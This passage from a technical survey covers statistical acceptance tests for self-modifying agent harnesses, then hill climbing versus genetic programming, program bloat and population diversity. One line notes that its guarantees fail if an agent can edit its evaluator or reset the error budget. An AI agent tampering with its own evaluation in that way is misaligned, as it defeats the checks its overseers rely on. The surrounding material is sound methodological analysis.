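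The test tasks must include some that the incumbent already solves. Agents often write edits in response to their failures, so testing only the failed tasks would miss any losses on the others. If an agent passes 90% of its tasks, an edit that fixes a tenth of its failures gains 1 percentage point, but loses 1.8 points if it also breaks 2% of the tasks the agent used to pass. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such losses with an acceptance rule that requires the measured gain on failures to exceed the largest loss allowed elsewhere plus the measurement error. As the agent approaches a perfect score, the possible gains shrink and verifying them takes more tests.

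### Racing and sequential tests

Testing every challenger on a fixed number of tasks wastes runs on those that are obviously bad or obviously good. *Racing* saves runs when there are many challengers. All variants attempt the same tasks in the same order, and after each block of tasks the search drops those that are clearly behind.

Testing 80 variants on 60 tasks takes 4,800 runs. Racing reduces this by dropping weak variants along the way. If the search drops the lower half after every 15 tasks, five blocks take 15 × (80 + 40 + 20 + 10 + 5) = 2,325 runs, and the last five variants have each attempted 75 tasks. However, this can drop good variants early. In a field that passes 40% of tasks, a variant that passes 50% has roughly a one-in-five chance of landing in the lower half of the first block, if the errors are independent. A more careful race drops a variant only when a paired test shows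 that it is significantly worse than the leader. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests in stages, on progressively larger sets of tasks. The winner of a race still needs a fresh test, because selecting the highest score favors variants that were lucky (the winner's curse).

For a single challenger, Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* decides after each result whether to stop. The tester chooses two hypotheses, for example that the challenger wins 50% of the disagreements or that it wins 75%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results so far under the second hypothesis, divided by their probability under the first. Its logarithm is a running total:

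```
total = 0
for each task on which exactly one version succeeds:
    if the challenger succeeded:  total += ln(0.75 / 0.50)   (+0.405)
    if the incumbent succeeded:   total += ln(0.25 / 0.50)   (−0.693)
    if total >= +2.94:  accept the challenger and stop
    if total <= −2.94:  keep the incumbent and stop
```

The bounds are plus and minus ln(0.95/0.05), which keeps both error rates at about 5%. The test accepts a challenger that wins its first eight disagreements and rejects one that loses its first five. If the challenger wins 75% of disagreements, the test ends after roughly 20 on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 38. Chess engine developers use this test to compare versions.

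With the second hypothesis set at 75%, a challenger's total drifts upwards only if it wins more than 63% of disagreements. A challenger that wins 60% is better than the incumbent, but its total drifts downwards because 0.6 × 0.405 is less than 0.4 × 0.693. To find smaller gains, the tester has to move the second hypothesis closer to 50%, which makes the test longer.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies a version of this test to self-modifying agents. It starts with a "wealth" of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each win and by 0.5 for each loss, and accepts the challenger if the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, the incumbent stays. When the challenger is no better, wealth does not grow on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the tester checks the result. An ordinary 5% test has an error rate above 5% if the tester checks it after every task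 and stops at the first favourable result.

### An error budget for the whole run

If each test has a 5% error rate, 100 useless challengers will produce five false acceptances on average. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a total error budget among all the tests in a run. With a budget of 5%, the k-th test gets an error rate of 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These rates never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of even one false acceptance is at most 5%, however long the run.

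The tests become stricter as the run continues. Under the betting rule above, the first challenger needs 10 straight wins and the tenth needs 19. The guarantee also requires fresh random samples and an agent that cannot edit the evaluator or reset the budget, even through an accepted change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds a correction for edits that change the conditions under which the agent is judged, but does not prove that the combined system is safe.

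### Whether stricter rules produce better programs

A rule that rejects everything makes no false acceptances, so a low false-acceptance rate does not show that a rule helps the search. ZayxShawn gave small Qwen models a harmful instruction and let them find the edit that removed it. A greedy rule, which accepts any change that raises the score, also accepted other edits, and 30 to 42% of all its acceptances brought no benefit. The betting rule accepted only the real improvement, but that improvement was worth more than 50 points and so was easy to detect. When the available gain was 18 points, the greedy rule gained all 18 on average and the betting rule gained 14.

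Wu and colleagues tested their budget on a small numerical problem with known answers. When they accepted any variant that did better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5% of runs had at least one false acceptance. The budgeted rule had none in 2,000 runs, and its final programs solved 77.7% of tasks, compared with 75.8% under the simpler rule, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each variant at the plain 5% level did equally well with fewer evaluations than the budgeted rule. In simulations with weaker improvements, the budgeted rule missed more of the useful changes than the plain 5% test and ended with lower scores.

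The most direct comparison is less favourable to strict rules. In Hu and Tang's planned runs, none of the alternatives they tested reliably beat greedy acceptance. On TREC, runs using paired tests at the 5% level finished 7.4 and 12.3 points behind greedy acceptance for the two models. This is partly because, with 16 selection tasks, such a test can accept a challenger only if it solves at least five more tasks than the incumbent, a lead of 31 points.

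Their theory gives a more flexible threshold for one challenger on fresh tasks. Let m be the average true effect of a proposed change, s the spread of those effects and e the standard error of the comparison. To maximise the expected gain in one round, the search should accept a change if its measured gain exceeds −m·e²/s². If changes do 2 points of harm on average, with s = 3 and e = 4.1, the threshold is 3.7 points, whereas a 5% significance test would require 6.7 points. If changes are neutral on average, any measured gain is enough. In practice m and s are hard to know, and a version of this rule that estimated them from earlier runs finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.1.

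These experiments used small models and edits to instructions, so the results may not hold for agents that rewrite code, but they suggest that using larger tests is safer than applying stricter rules to small ones. A false acceptance matters more if the change is harmful than if it has no effect, and most of the errors that the budget prevented in the simulations were harmless.

### Wearing out a test set

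Repeated selection fits a program to its test even when the program is deterministic and every score is exact. For example, suppose a program stores a random answer to each of 60 yes-or-no questions, so about 30 are right. Each variant changes a different stored answer, and the search keeps the variant if the score rises. After 60 variants, the program scores 100%, but it would still be right only half the time on new questions.

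The scores have revealed the answer key one item at a time. Real edits rarely affect just one answer, but each accepted edit still fits the program a little more closely to the particular tasks in the test. The usual error calculations assume that the choice of variants didn't depend on earlier scores from the same test, which is false from the second round of a search onward.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, limit how much the scores reveal. They designed their algorithm for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard:

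```
best = minus infinity
for each submitted variant:
    if score(variant) > best + margin:
        best = score(variant), rounded to a multiple of the margin
    report best
```

Changing one answer among 60 moves the score by only 1.7 points, less than the 5-point margin, so it gives the search above no information. The reported best can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions are made. This limits the number of possible feedback sequences enough for ordinary sampling theory to cover all of them. For k submissions and n test items, the worst-case error grows as the cube root of log(k)/n, whereas on a leaderboard that reports every score it can grow as √k.

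The Ladder's guarantee is weak for small tests. Leaving out constant factors, it bounds the error at 42 points for 80 variants and 60 tasks, and at about 8 points if there are 10,000 tasks. The worst case it guards against may also be rare. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting on data from a real competition, and their leaderboard did not differ significantly from the ordinary one. The Ladder discards every true gain smaller than its margin.

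*Thresholdout*, a *reusable holdout* algorithm from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), lets the searcher work freely on a training set and ask questions about a second, hidden set. If results on the two sets roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they disagree, it returns the hidden result with random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number of these disagreements. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the hidden set.

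The simplest protection is to keep some tasks out of the search. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused tasks, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain. The tasks stay held out only as long as nobody uses their results to choose the next version. Fresh tests are easy to produce when a program can generate the inputs, as for a sorting routine, but realistic software tasks are much harder to replace.

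### Accepting ties and losses

Schmidhuber describes a variant of the Gödel machine that also accepts ties, switching when it can prove that the change does no harm. A tied test score is much weaker evidence than such a proof, because when two versions tie on 60 tasks, either could still be better by several points.

Rules that accept a challenger if it is "not much worse" can also let small losses add up. If each accepted change may lower the score by up to 1 point, 20 changes may lower it by up to 20. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that studied this gradual deterioration in updates to medical prediction models.

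*Simulated annealing* always accepts a better variant, and deliberately accepts one that is worse by d points with probability exp(−d/T). The temperature T starts high and falls during the run. The search accepts a 1-point loss 37% of the time at T = 1, and less than 2% of the time at T = 0.25.

This lets the search leave a local optimum, though not necessarily quickly. In the four-bit trap, the shortest route from 0000 to 1111 includes three 1-point losses. A search that changes one random bit at a time at T = 1 has about a 1 in 214 chance of taking this route in the next four steps. If it accepted every change regardless of score, the chance would be 3 in 32, but it would leave 1111 just as readily.

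A noisy evaluator also makes the search accept some worse versions, as simulated annealing does deliberately. When the two versions are scored on separate sets of 60 tasks, a challenger that is 3 points worse gets the higher score about a third of the time. Unlike the temperature in annealing, this noise doesn't fall as the run goes on.

A search can tolerate losses more safely if it separates the program it explores from the program it would release. It can let the exploratory program get worse for a while and replace the release program only after a strict test on fresh tasks. The separation is less complete when an agent modifies itself, because a worse agent may also write worse variants. The Gödel machine handles this case in principle by counting all future reward instead of the current score. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year life spends 10 years building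 faster hardware because it has proved that the remaining 90 will more than make up for the loss.

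## Experiments on hill climbing against populations in genetic programming

A population of 500 programs needs 500 evaluations in every generation, where one evaluation means scoring one program once. Hill climbing can use the same 500 evaluations to try 500 successive changes to a single program. Keeping a population is therefore worthwhile only if it leads to a good program in fewer evaluations overall. Several groups compared the two methods in the 1990s, mostly by counting evaluations, on problems small enough to run dozens or hundreds of times.

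### The Royal Road

The best-known comparison used strings of bits, not programs. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tested a function called R1, which divides 64 bits into eight blocks of eight. A block adds 8 points if all its bits are 1 and nothing otherwise, so the best string scores 64. They had designed such "Royal Road" functions to suit a genetic algorithm, because they expected different strings to complete different blocks and crossover to combine them. They also expected hill climbing to do badly, because a block with seven correct bits scores the same as a block with none.

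| Search | Average evaluations to find the best string (200 runs) |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | never found it within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | never found it within 256,000 |

Random-mutation hill climbing flips one random bit and keeps the result if the score is equal or higher. It needed a tenth of the genetic algorithm's evaluations. Accepting ties is essential here because it lets the climber change an unfinished block freely until all eight bits happen to be 1. After that, it rejects any flip that would break the block. The other two climbers, in their standard form, move only to a higher score.

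The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of "hitchhiking", the accidental spread of bad parts, which Goldberg and Deb also described. As copies of a string with a finished block take over the population, few 1s remain in the positions where that string had 0s. This happens especially next to the finished block, because crossover rarely separates those 0s from the block.

### When recombination should win

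Mitchell and her co-authors also calculated how fast recombination could be if nothing went wrong. Their ideal version draws a new random string at each step and copies any newly completed block into a saved string.

```
climber, one block alone:   301.2 evaluations
climber, eight blocks:      301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/8) = 6,549
ideal recombination:        256 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/8)       = 696
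```

Each flip by the climber changes only one of the eight blocks, hence the factor of 8. A new random string gives every block a fresh 1-in-256 chance of being complete. The sum in brackets accounts for the wait until the last block is complete. Ideal recombination is therefore faster by a factor roughly equal to the number of blocks.

The ideal genetic algorithm is not a usable method, because it must be told in advance which blocks matter. The real one took 88 times as many evaluations. To come closer to the ideal, it needs a large enough population, and slow enough selection, to keep both values of every bit in the population. Selection must also be strong enough to preserve finished blocks, and crossover must combine two of them faster than new ones appear. These requirements conflict, since a mutation rate that keeps the population varied also breaks finished blocks.

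A second function, R4, has 128 bits and 16 blocks, and rewards a string for completing neighbouring pairs of blocks, then groups of four and eight. In 37 runs of up to a million evaluations, the genetic algorithm and the climber took about as long to complete a first block. The genetic algorithm completed pairs and groups of four much faster, and completed groups of four about twice as often. Neither completed a group of eight.

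This is weaker evidence for populations than it may seem, because the averages include only the runs that reached each level. R4 also gives no points for a second block unless it completes a pair, so a climber can lose that block without penalty. This could not happen under R1. A population can keep the two blocks in different strings. Prügel-Bennett (2004), in *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing*, found a more general advantage on another artificial problem, a steady slope interrupted by hurdles. A genetic algorithm beat two kinds of hill climber there even without crossover, and by much more with it.

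Crossover is also easier on bit strings than on programs. In a bit string, a block keeps its position and so has the same effect. A branch moved from one program tree to another may receive different inputs or feed its result into a different calculation.

### Koza's Boolean problems

In *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, Juels and Wattenberg tried hill climbing on the 11-multiplexer, one of Koza's test problems. It is a larger version of the 6-multiplexer, in which three input bits select one of the other eight. A program's score is how many of the 2,048 possible inputs it answers correctly.

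Their climber starts from a single input variable. It replaces one randomly chosen item in the tree, adding or removing branches if the new item takes a different number of arguments, and accepts ties. In 100 runs it needed 19,235 evaluations on average to find a correct program. Koza had reported an average of 46,667 over 21 runs of genetic programming. Another set of 54 runs, with a population of 4,000, allows a comparison at fixed budgets:

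| Evaluations | Genetic programming: runs solved | Hill climbing: runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 28% | 98% |
| 60,000 | 78% | 99% |
| 80,000 | 90% | 100% |

Juels and Wattenberg offer a partial explanation. With these changes, the search has no strict local optima for any Boolean target, so a climber that accepts ties can always find a change that does not lower the score. This does not guarantee a route to the answer.

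Koza's runs and the hill climber differed in more than the number of programs. Koza's runs used only crossover, while the climber made small edits to single items, so the edits may explain some of the climber's advantage. With a population of 4,000, 40,000 evaluations cover only ten generations, and a smaller population might have finished sooner. A computer with enough processors could also test a whole generation at once, while a single climber needs the result of each change before making the next.

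The figures for genetic programming also came from Koza's publications, not from new runs under the same conditions. In *Challenges with Verification, Repeatability, and Meaningful Comparison in Genetic Programming*, Daida, Ampy and colleagues showed that loopholes in reporting can produce apparent gains of up to a factor of 100 without any real change to the method. The climber's advantage in average evaluations was a factor of 2.4, which is well within that range.

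Lang (1995), in *Hill Climbing Beats Genetic Search on a Boolean Circuit Synthesis Problem of Koza's*, tested hill climbing on a task from Koza's 1992 book. Koza had shown that genetic programming needed less effort on this task than generating programs at random. Lang found that hill climbing was more efficient than genetic programming. The best results came from crossing the current best program with completely random expressions instead of other high-scoring programs. Lang concluded that, for this task, pieces of good programs perhaps have no special value when moved into other programs.

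Koza replied with *A Response to the ML-95 paper entitled "Hill climbing beats genetic search"* (1995), a 24-page document distributed on 11 July at the conference where Lang's paper appeared. The later multiplexer result makes it more plausible that a climber can beat genetic programming on small Boolean tasks. But later work also shows that populations do better than climbers on some other problems, so Lang's result does not extend to populations in general.

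### Giving both searches the same moves

A fairer test gives the climber and the population the same representation and the same kinds of change. Oppacher and O'Reilly (1994) compared genetic programming, using three kinds of crossover, with simulated annealing and a hill climber. All stored programs as trees of variable size, and the results favoured none of them. In a companion paper, O'Reilly and Oppacher took problems previously tackled only with genetic programming and reported that annealing or hill climbing also worked on every one they had tried. Much of the early success of genetic programming may therefore have come from storing programs as trees.

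Oppacher and O'Reilly (1995) then added crossover to the two single-program searches. With crossover, the searches solved some problems with fewer evaluations and a higher success rate than genetic programming. They also improved genetic programming by running a hill climber from a few members of the population at regular intervals. In *A Comparative Analysis of Genetic Programming*, O'Reilly and Oppacher again found that such hybrids beat the standard method, so a designer does not have to choose between hill climbing and genetic programming.

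Juels and Wattenberg's second problem, scheduling jobs on machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible, shows how much the moves matter. Their climber beat a published genetic algorithm. They then built a new genetic algorithm that used the climber's encoding and mutation, with a crossover based on the same move. Each search had 150,000 evaluations per run, and the results for the new algorithm and the climber are averages over 100 runs.

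| Finishing time (lower is better) | 10 jobs, 10 machines | 20 jobs, 5 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Published genetic algorithm | 977 | 1,215 |
| Hill climber | 966 | 1,205 |
| New genetic algorithm | 956 | 1,193 |
| Best known | 930 | 1,165 |

The population now beat the climber by about 1%, a small lead but about seven times the standard error on both problems. Changing the encoding and moves improved the genetic algorithm by about twice that lead.

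Langdon lists the estimated number of program tests that each method needs on the Santa Fe ant problem. Changing only the type of mutation reverses the ranking. One version replaces a branch with a new one that is 50–150% of its size, while the other chooses the new branch's size based on the sizes of the program's existing subtrees.

| Thousands of program tests | 50–150% mutation | Subtree-sized mutation |
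|---|---|---|
| Strict hill climbing | 186 | 738 |
| Hill climbing | 955 | 1,671 |
| Simulated annealing | 748 | 435 |
| Population, mutation only | 266 | 390 |

The strict climber is the most efficient of the four with the first kind of mutation, and the population is the most efficient with the second. Standard genetic programming, at 450,000, does worse than the mutation-only population in both columns. The lowest figure in Langdon's list, 136,000, comes from another population that used mutation and a limit on program size. A population can therefore be useful on this problem even though crossover adds little.

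The strict climber's lead over the ordinary one also shows that accepting ties, which helped so much on R1, doesn't always help. The population's results vary least between the two columns, so a population may be the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which mutation suits the problem.

### Populations that descend from one program

One explanation for the similar results is that a population may soon come to resemble a single climber. In 1999, McPhee and Hopper traced the ancestry of programs in genetic programming runs, assigning each child to the lineage of the parent that supplied the root of its tree. *An Analysis of Diversity in Genetic Programming* (Gustafson, 2004) reports that they found the final population often descended from a single member of the first generation, and that the other lineages often disappeared early in the run.

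Gustafson uses a simplified tournament to show how quickly this can happen. The search sorts N programs by score into k equal groups and draws one entrant from each, so the winner always comes from the top group. If children keep their parents' scores, at most N/k^t lineages remain after t generations. With 500 programs and k = 4, that is at most 125 lineages after one generation, 31 after two, 7 after three and one after four. Under purely random selection, a population of 500 would take about 1,000 generations on average to reach one lineage.

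Early loss of lineages can be a sign that selection is working. If children score much like their parents, the best lineages keep winning and the others die out. More lineages survive when crossover makes children's scores unpredictable, but only because good parents then have no reliable advantage.

Programs with a shared lineage can still differ, because lineage is traced only through the parent that supplied the root, and crossover may have brought in branches from other programs. But the upper parts of the trees tend to become fixed first, so most later changes are near the leaves. The search then resembles making many small edits to one program, using code from the population.

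Gustafson tested whether keeping more lineages would help. For each place in a tournament, the search picked a random surviving lineage, then a random member of it, so small lineages were as likely to enter as large ones. On the ant problem, the best program missed 10.9 pellets on average instead of 15.1, though Gustafson does not report the difference as statistically significant. Runs also found their best program about 20 generations later, which suggests that they got stuck less quickly.

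On two other problems, keeping more lineages made the results significantly worse. On even-5 parity, where the program must tell whether an even number of its five inputs are 1, the average number of wrong answers out of 32 rose from 6.7 to 9.0. On the other problem, fitting a formula to a curve, the average error more than doubled.

Gustafson interprets the results to mean that hill climbing works well on parity, as it does on the multiplexer, so a population does better there when it concentrates on one family, while the deceptive ant problem is better suited to several searches in parallel. The experiment fits this interpretation but does not separate it from two other effects of the new rule, weaker selection and smaller programs. Size matters because a parity program needs all five inputs, and a smaller one is more likely to lack one.

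### From small problems to large programs

A tenfold difference over 200 runs is not due to chance, so these experiments can show which of two searches takes less computation on a particular small problem. They don't show how the ranking changes with size, because both problems have small solutions. The correct multiplexer programs had 88 items on average, and the shortest complete ant program has 11.

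The Royal Road analysis suggests that size could matter a great deal. Ideal recombination would be about 118 times faster than the hill climber with 100 eight-bit blocks, compared with 9 times on R1, which has eight blocks. That advantage depends on parts that earn points separately and work equally well in any string. Many parts of a large program depend on one another, and crossover may break more of these connections as the program grows.

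The evaluation budgets in these experiments are also hard to transfer to searches that call a large language model for every variant. These experiments could use tens or hundreds of thousands of evaluations because each candidate took almost no time to produce and test. A search that uses a language model may end after fewer variants than the 4,000 in Koza's first generation.

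## Experiments on program growth and loss of variety

Most of these experiments were too short to show what happens when a population keeps evolving after it stops improving. Two failures are common in longer runs. The programs may grow without getting better, which is called *bloat*, or they may become too alike for selection to make progress. The second failure is called *premature convergence* if it happens before the search has found a good program.

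### How fast programs grow

Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, ran genetic programming for up to a million generations with very loose limits on program size. The programs had to approximate the curve x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points, and the search used seven-way tournaments and crossover without mutation. A program's size is the number of *nodes* (functions and terminals) in its tree. The table shows the growth curve fitted to generations 10 to 1,000 of the first run at each population size.

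| Population | Size at generation g | g = 10 | g = 100 | g = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8.65 × g^1.20 | 140 | 2,200 | 34,000 |
| 500 | 1.3 × g^1.56 | 47 | 1,700 | 62,000 |
| 48 | 0.75 × g^1.63 | 32 | 1,400 | 58,000 |

The largest programs reached almost 400 million nodes. Across the ten runs with 4,000 programs, the exponent relating program size to the number of generations ranged from 1.1 to 1.9. Doubling the number of generations doubles program size if the exponent is 1 and quadruples it if the exponent is 2.

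Langdon's *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* gives a reason to expect exponents that rise towards 2. Crossover makes trees deeper at a roughly constant rate, and evolved trees have about the same shape as random ones, whose size grows with the square of their depth. On a similar curve-fitting task, trees gained an average of 2.4 levels per generation. The exponent was about 1.0 over generations 12 to 50 and 1.9 over generations 12 to 400.

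Very little of this code affects the output. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) evolved programs for the 6-multiplexer with a population of 500. The first run stopped after 5,355 generations, when a program reached the limit of a million nodes. On average, only 497 nodes per program could affect the output.

### The size equation

If subtree crossover treats both parents alike, it removes as much code as it inserts, on average. The textbook chapter *GP Theory and its Applications* derives from this that the expected average size of the next generation equals the expected average size of the selected parents. Programs can therefore grow on average only if selection favours larger ones.

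The result takes a convenient form when the chance of selection is proportional to the score. Let s be a program's size, f its score and N the number of programs. Each program becomes a parent with probability f/(N × mean f), so

```
expected new mean size = sum of s × f / (N × mean f)
                       = mean(s × f) / mean(f)

expected change        = mean(s × f) / mean(f) - mean(s)
                       = (mean(s × f) - mean(s) × mean(f)) / mean(f)
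                       = Cov(s, f) / mean(f)
```

The covariance, Cov(s, f), is positive when larger programs tend to score higher. Poli and McPhee (2008) point out in *CES-480 Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* that this is a case of Price's theorem, which Langdon used to track the loss of multiplication in the MAX problem.

Consider four programs with sizes 3, 7, 11 and 19 and scores 2, 4, 5 and 5:

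```
mean size     = 10
mean score    = 4
mean(s × f)   = (6 + 28 + 55 + 95) / 4 = 46
covariance    = 46 - 10 × 4            = 6
growth        = 6 / 4                  = 1.5 nodes
```

The next generation should average 11.5 nodes, even though the largest program scores no better than the one with 11. The growth comes from the small programs' low scores. With tournaments, the chances of selection under that method replace f/(N × mean f), and the rest of the argument is the same.

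If selection ignores the score, a program's size has no effect on its chance of reproducing, so the expected change in size is zero. Langdon and Poli, in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, compared runs with and without selection on the Santa Fe ant problem and concluded that selection causes the growth. The comparison gave the same result with mutation in place of crossover. When Langdon turned selection off in the multiplexer runs, average size fluctuated with no steady trend. These fluctuations can end in collapse, because once the trees are all tiny, crossover has almost nothing to exchange and they stay that way.

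### Why selection favours larger programs

The size equation does not explain why larger programs reproduce more often once scores have stopped rising. One explanation is that there are more large programs than small ones. Beyond a certain size, the share of programs that achieve a given score barely changes with size, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially. A binary tree with 5 terminals can have 14 shapes, while one with 10 can have 4,862. Late in a run, most surviving variants only match their parents' score, and most programs with that score are large.

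This explanation applies to any search that changes program length, and it accounts for the trees' shape as well as their growth. On the ant problem, hill climbing and simulated annealing also produced bloat with one kind of mutation. With another kind, which left length unchanged on average, these single-program searches stopped producing bloat, but the programs in populations still grew. The supply of long programs is therefore probably not the only cause.

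Another explanation is that useless code protects a program's children. If 497 nodes matter in a program of 2,000, a random crossover point lands on one of them 25% of the time. If 497 matter in a program of a million, that falls to 0.05%. A larger program therefore has more children that work as well as it does.

The multiplexer runs support this. Large programs contained many branches that returned the same value for every input, so changes inside those branches usually had no effect. In the 500 generations after the whole population first reached a perfect score, 99.6% of crossovers changed only code inside such branches, and fewer than three of the 500 children per generation scored below perfect. Langdon also checked whether spare copies of the solution protected the programs, but found almost exactly one complete solution per program for thousands of generations.

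*The Evolution of Size and Shape*, a 1999 book chapter, found in several experiments that protection only partly explains program growth. It proposed the abundance of long programs as the main cause. The protective account also does not predict how fast programs should grow, and some versions wrongly predicted exponential growth.

A third explanation is *removal bias*. Useless code tends to sit in small branches near the tips of the tree. Crossover that removes one of these branches does no harm, and the branch it inserts is larger on average. Removing a large branch is more likely to damage working code. Unharmed children therefore tend to be larger than their parents, and selection keeps them.

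In one multiplexer run, Langdon examined 6,695 children that scored worse than their two perfect parents. Compared with the parent that supplied the root, 51% were smaller, 30% were larger and 19% were the same size. Worse children were expected to be smaller, but the size of that parent mattered much more. In 90% of cases, the parent was already smaller than the population average, as expected if small programs have less protective code.

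According to the most recent of the four explanations, *crossover bias*, crossover spreads out program sizes without changing their average. For example, if two 11-node programs swap a single terminal for a nine-node branch, the children have 19 and 3 nodes. Repeated crossover produces many tiny programs, which usually cannot solve the task. Selection discards them, so the average size rises in every generation.

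The sizes in Langdon's populations roughly followed the distribution that this theory predicts, but groups of programs were closer in size than it allows. Crossover bias also cannot explain bloat in runs that used only mutation. It may still add to growth when a search uses crossover, and the four mechanisms can operate together, since each makes small programs less likely to be selected.

Even very weak selection can sustain the growth. In one curve-fitting run with 500 programs, Langdon and Banzhaf found an average of 0.38 lower-scoring programs per generation after the last improvement. That was enough to double the average program size over the remaining 2,819 generations. Selection pressure disappears when every program has the same score. This happened often in the multiplexer runs, which may be why their exponent reached only 1.5 after 600 generations.

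### Keeping programs small

The simplest way to control program growth is to limit size or depth. Programs reach the usual limits quickly. If a population starts at a depth of 3.64 levels and gains 1.2 levels per generation, Koza's limit of 17 levels should begin to affect it after about 12 generations. In a run on another curve-fitting task, Langdon found that the limited and unlimited populations began to differ at about that point.

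Many systems discard a child that exceeds the size or depth limit and copy a parent into the next generation instead. This favors programs just below the limit, which are often copied unchanged because their children often exceed it. According to *GP Theory and its Applications*, depth limits then fill the population with bushy trees and size limits fill it with long, thin ones. Giving the oversized child a score of zero, or repeating the crossover at different points, avoids this. The chapter suggests setting the limit 50–200% above the estimated size of the smallest solution.

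*Parsimony pressure* subtracts a penalty c from a program's score f for each of its s nodes, so the adjusted score is f − c × s. The result depends heavily on c. The table shows the adjusted scores of the four programs from the size equation for two values of c.

| Size | Score | Adjusted, c = 0.171 | Adjusted, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.49 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.80 | −0.2 |
| 11 | 5 | 3.11 | −1.6 |
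| 19 | 5 | 1.74 | −6.4 |

The 11-node program ranks first with the smaller penalty, but the three-node program ranks first with the larger one, even though it has the lowest score. A search that keeps using the larger penalty ends with tiny, useless programs, and the textbook chapter reports this outcome when c is too high. If c is too low, the programs still bloat.

The smaller value in the table comes from a rule that Poli and McPhee derived, c = Cov(s, f)/Var(s). The variance of the four sizes is 35, so c is 6/35, or 0.171. This makes the covariance between size and adjusted score zero, so the expected average size stays at 10 nodes. The search must recalculate c every generation. In 6-multiplexer runs, versions of this method held the average size close to 150 nodes for 500 generations, or made it rise and fall on a schedule. Controlling size is useful only if the target is large enough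 for a solution.

The *Tarpeian method* gives a score of zero to a random share of the programs that are larger than average. The search never runs these programs, which saves time. If a large population contained the four example programs in equal numbers, zeroing 48% of those with 11 or 19 nodes would keep the average size at 10. *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming* (Poli, 2010) shows how to adjust this share during a run so that the average size follows a chosen target.

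A *lexicographic tournament* uses size only to break ties. It would select the 11-node program over the 19-node one, which has the same score, but would never select the three-node program, which scores worse, over either. It needs no penalty setting, but it has no effect without ties. Ties are common on the 6-multiplexer, which has only 65 possible scores, but two approximations to a curve rarely have exactly the same error early in a run. Treating scores within a small range as tied lets size decide more tournaments, at the risk of discarding small improvements.

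### Measuring variety

The variety in a population depends on whether one counts programs, behaviours or scores. The formulas `x*x + 1`, `1 + x*x`, `x*x + x` and `x*x` are four different programs. They have three behaviours, because the first two always give the same answer. On the test from the first section they have only two scores, because the last two both have a total error of 4.

Structural measures of variety count distinct programs, or the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Behavioural measures compare the programs' answers or scores. Ancestry measures, such as Gustafson's count of lineages, show how many members of an early generation still have descendants.

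These measures can disagree completely. When every program in a generation of Langdon's multiplexer runs had the same score, nearly all of them were still different. The reason can be seen in the later, longer runs, where the working code was a few hundred nodes around the root, almost identical throughout the population and little changed over 100 generations. The useless code around it varied freely, so a count of distinct programs would have shown no loss of variety.

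Populations quickly become uniform under seven-way tournaments. Langdon and Banzhaf followed late improvements in two curve-fitting runs. One took over a population of 48 in four generations, and the other took over a population of 500 in about six. The takeover formula gives shorter times, 2.7 and 4.1 generations, probably because it doesn't account for crossover damaging some of the copies.

### Loss of variety and the final score

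The same experiments allow a rough comparison between population sizes. In the table, a point is matched if the program's answer is within 0.01 of the correct value.

| Population | Runs | Best programs | Programs scored in the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | nine runs matched all 48 points, one matched 47 | 25 million |
| 500 | 6 | two runs matched fewer than half | 56 million |
| 48 | 11 | no run matched all 48, three matched at least 40 | 48 million |

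The small populations failed because they converged too early, not because they had too few evaluations. The first run with 48 programs used almost twice as many evaluations as the first run with 4,000. In the 48-program run, the best program from generation 19 onwards returned 0.0769947 for every input. Some earlier programs had matched more of the points, but their total error was higher, so selection removed them. The population then evolved variants of a constant for nearly a million generations, and in 90% of those generations every program had the same score.

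The smaller populations had higher limits on program size, and random drift is stronger in them, so loss of variety may not account for the whole difference. A population of 50 in Langdon's earlier work shows the same failure more directly. A high-scoring program with three nodes had appeared by generation 7, and after generation 35 about 90% of the population were copies of it.

A search can still make progress after its population converges. In the first run with 500 programs, every program had the same score in 30% of generations, yet the search found its last improvement in generation 108,763 of 111,582. The programs still differed in structure, so crossover could produce something new. Adding variety can also make results worse, as Gustafson's method of keeping more lineages did on parity and curve fitting.

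### Ways to preserve variety

*Islands* divide the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. In a single population of 1,000, a new best program takes over in about 4.5 generations at tournament size 7. Suppose the population is instead split into ten islands of 100 in a ring, and each sends programs to both neighbours every 20 generations. The new program then needs five exchanges to reach the farthest island, which takes at least 80 generations. The other islands can explore alternatives during that time, but they also have to wait for a discovery that would help them. Small islands also lose variety faster by chance.

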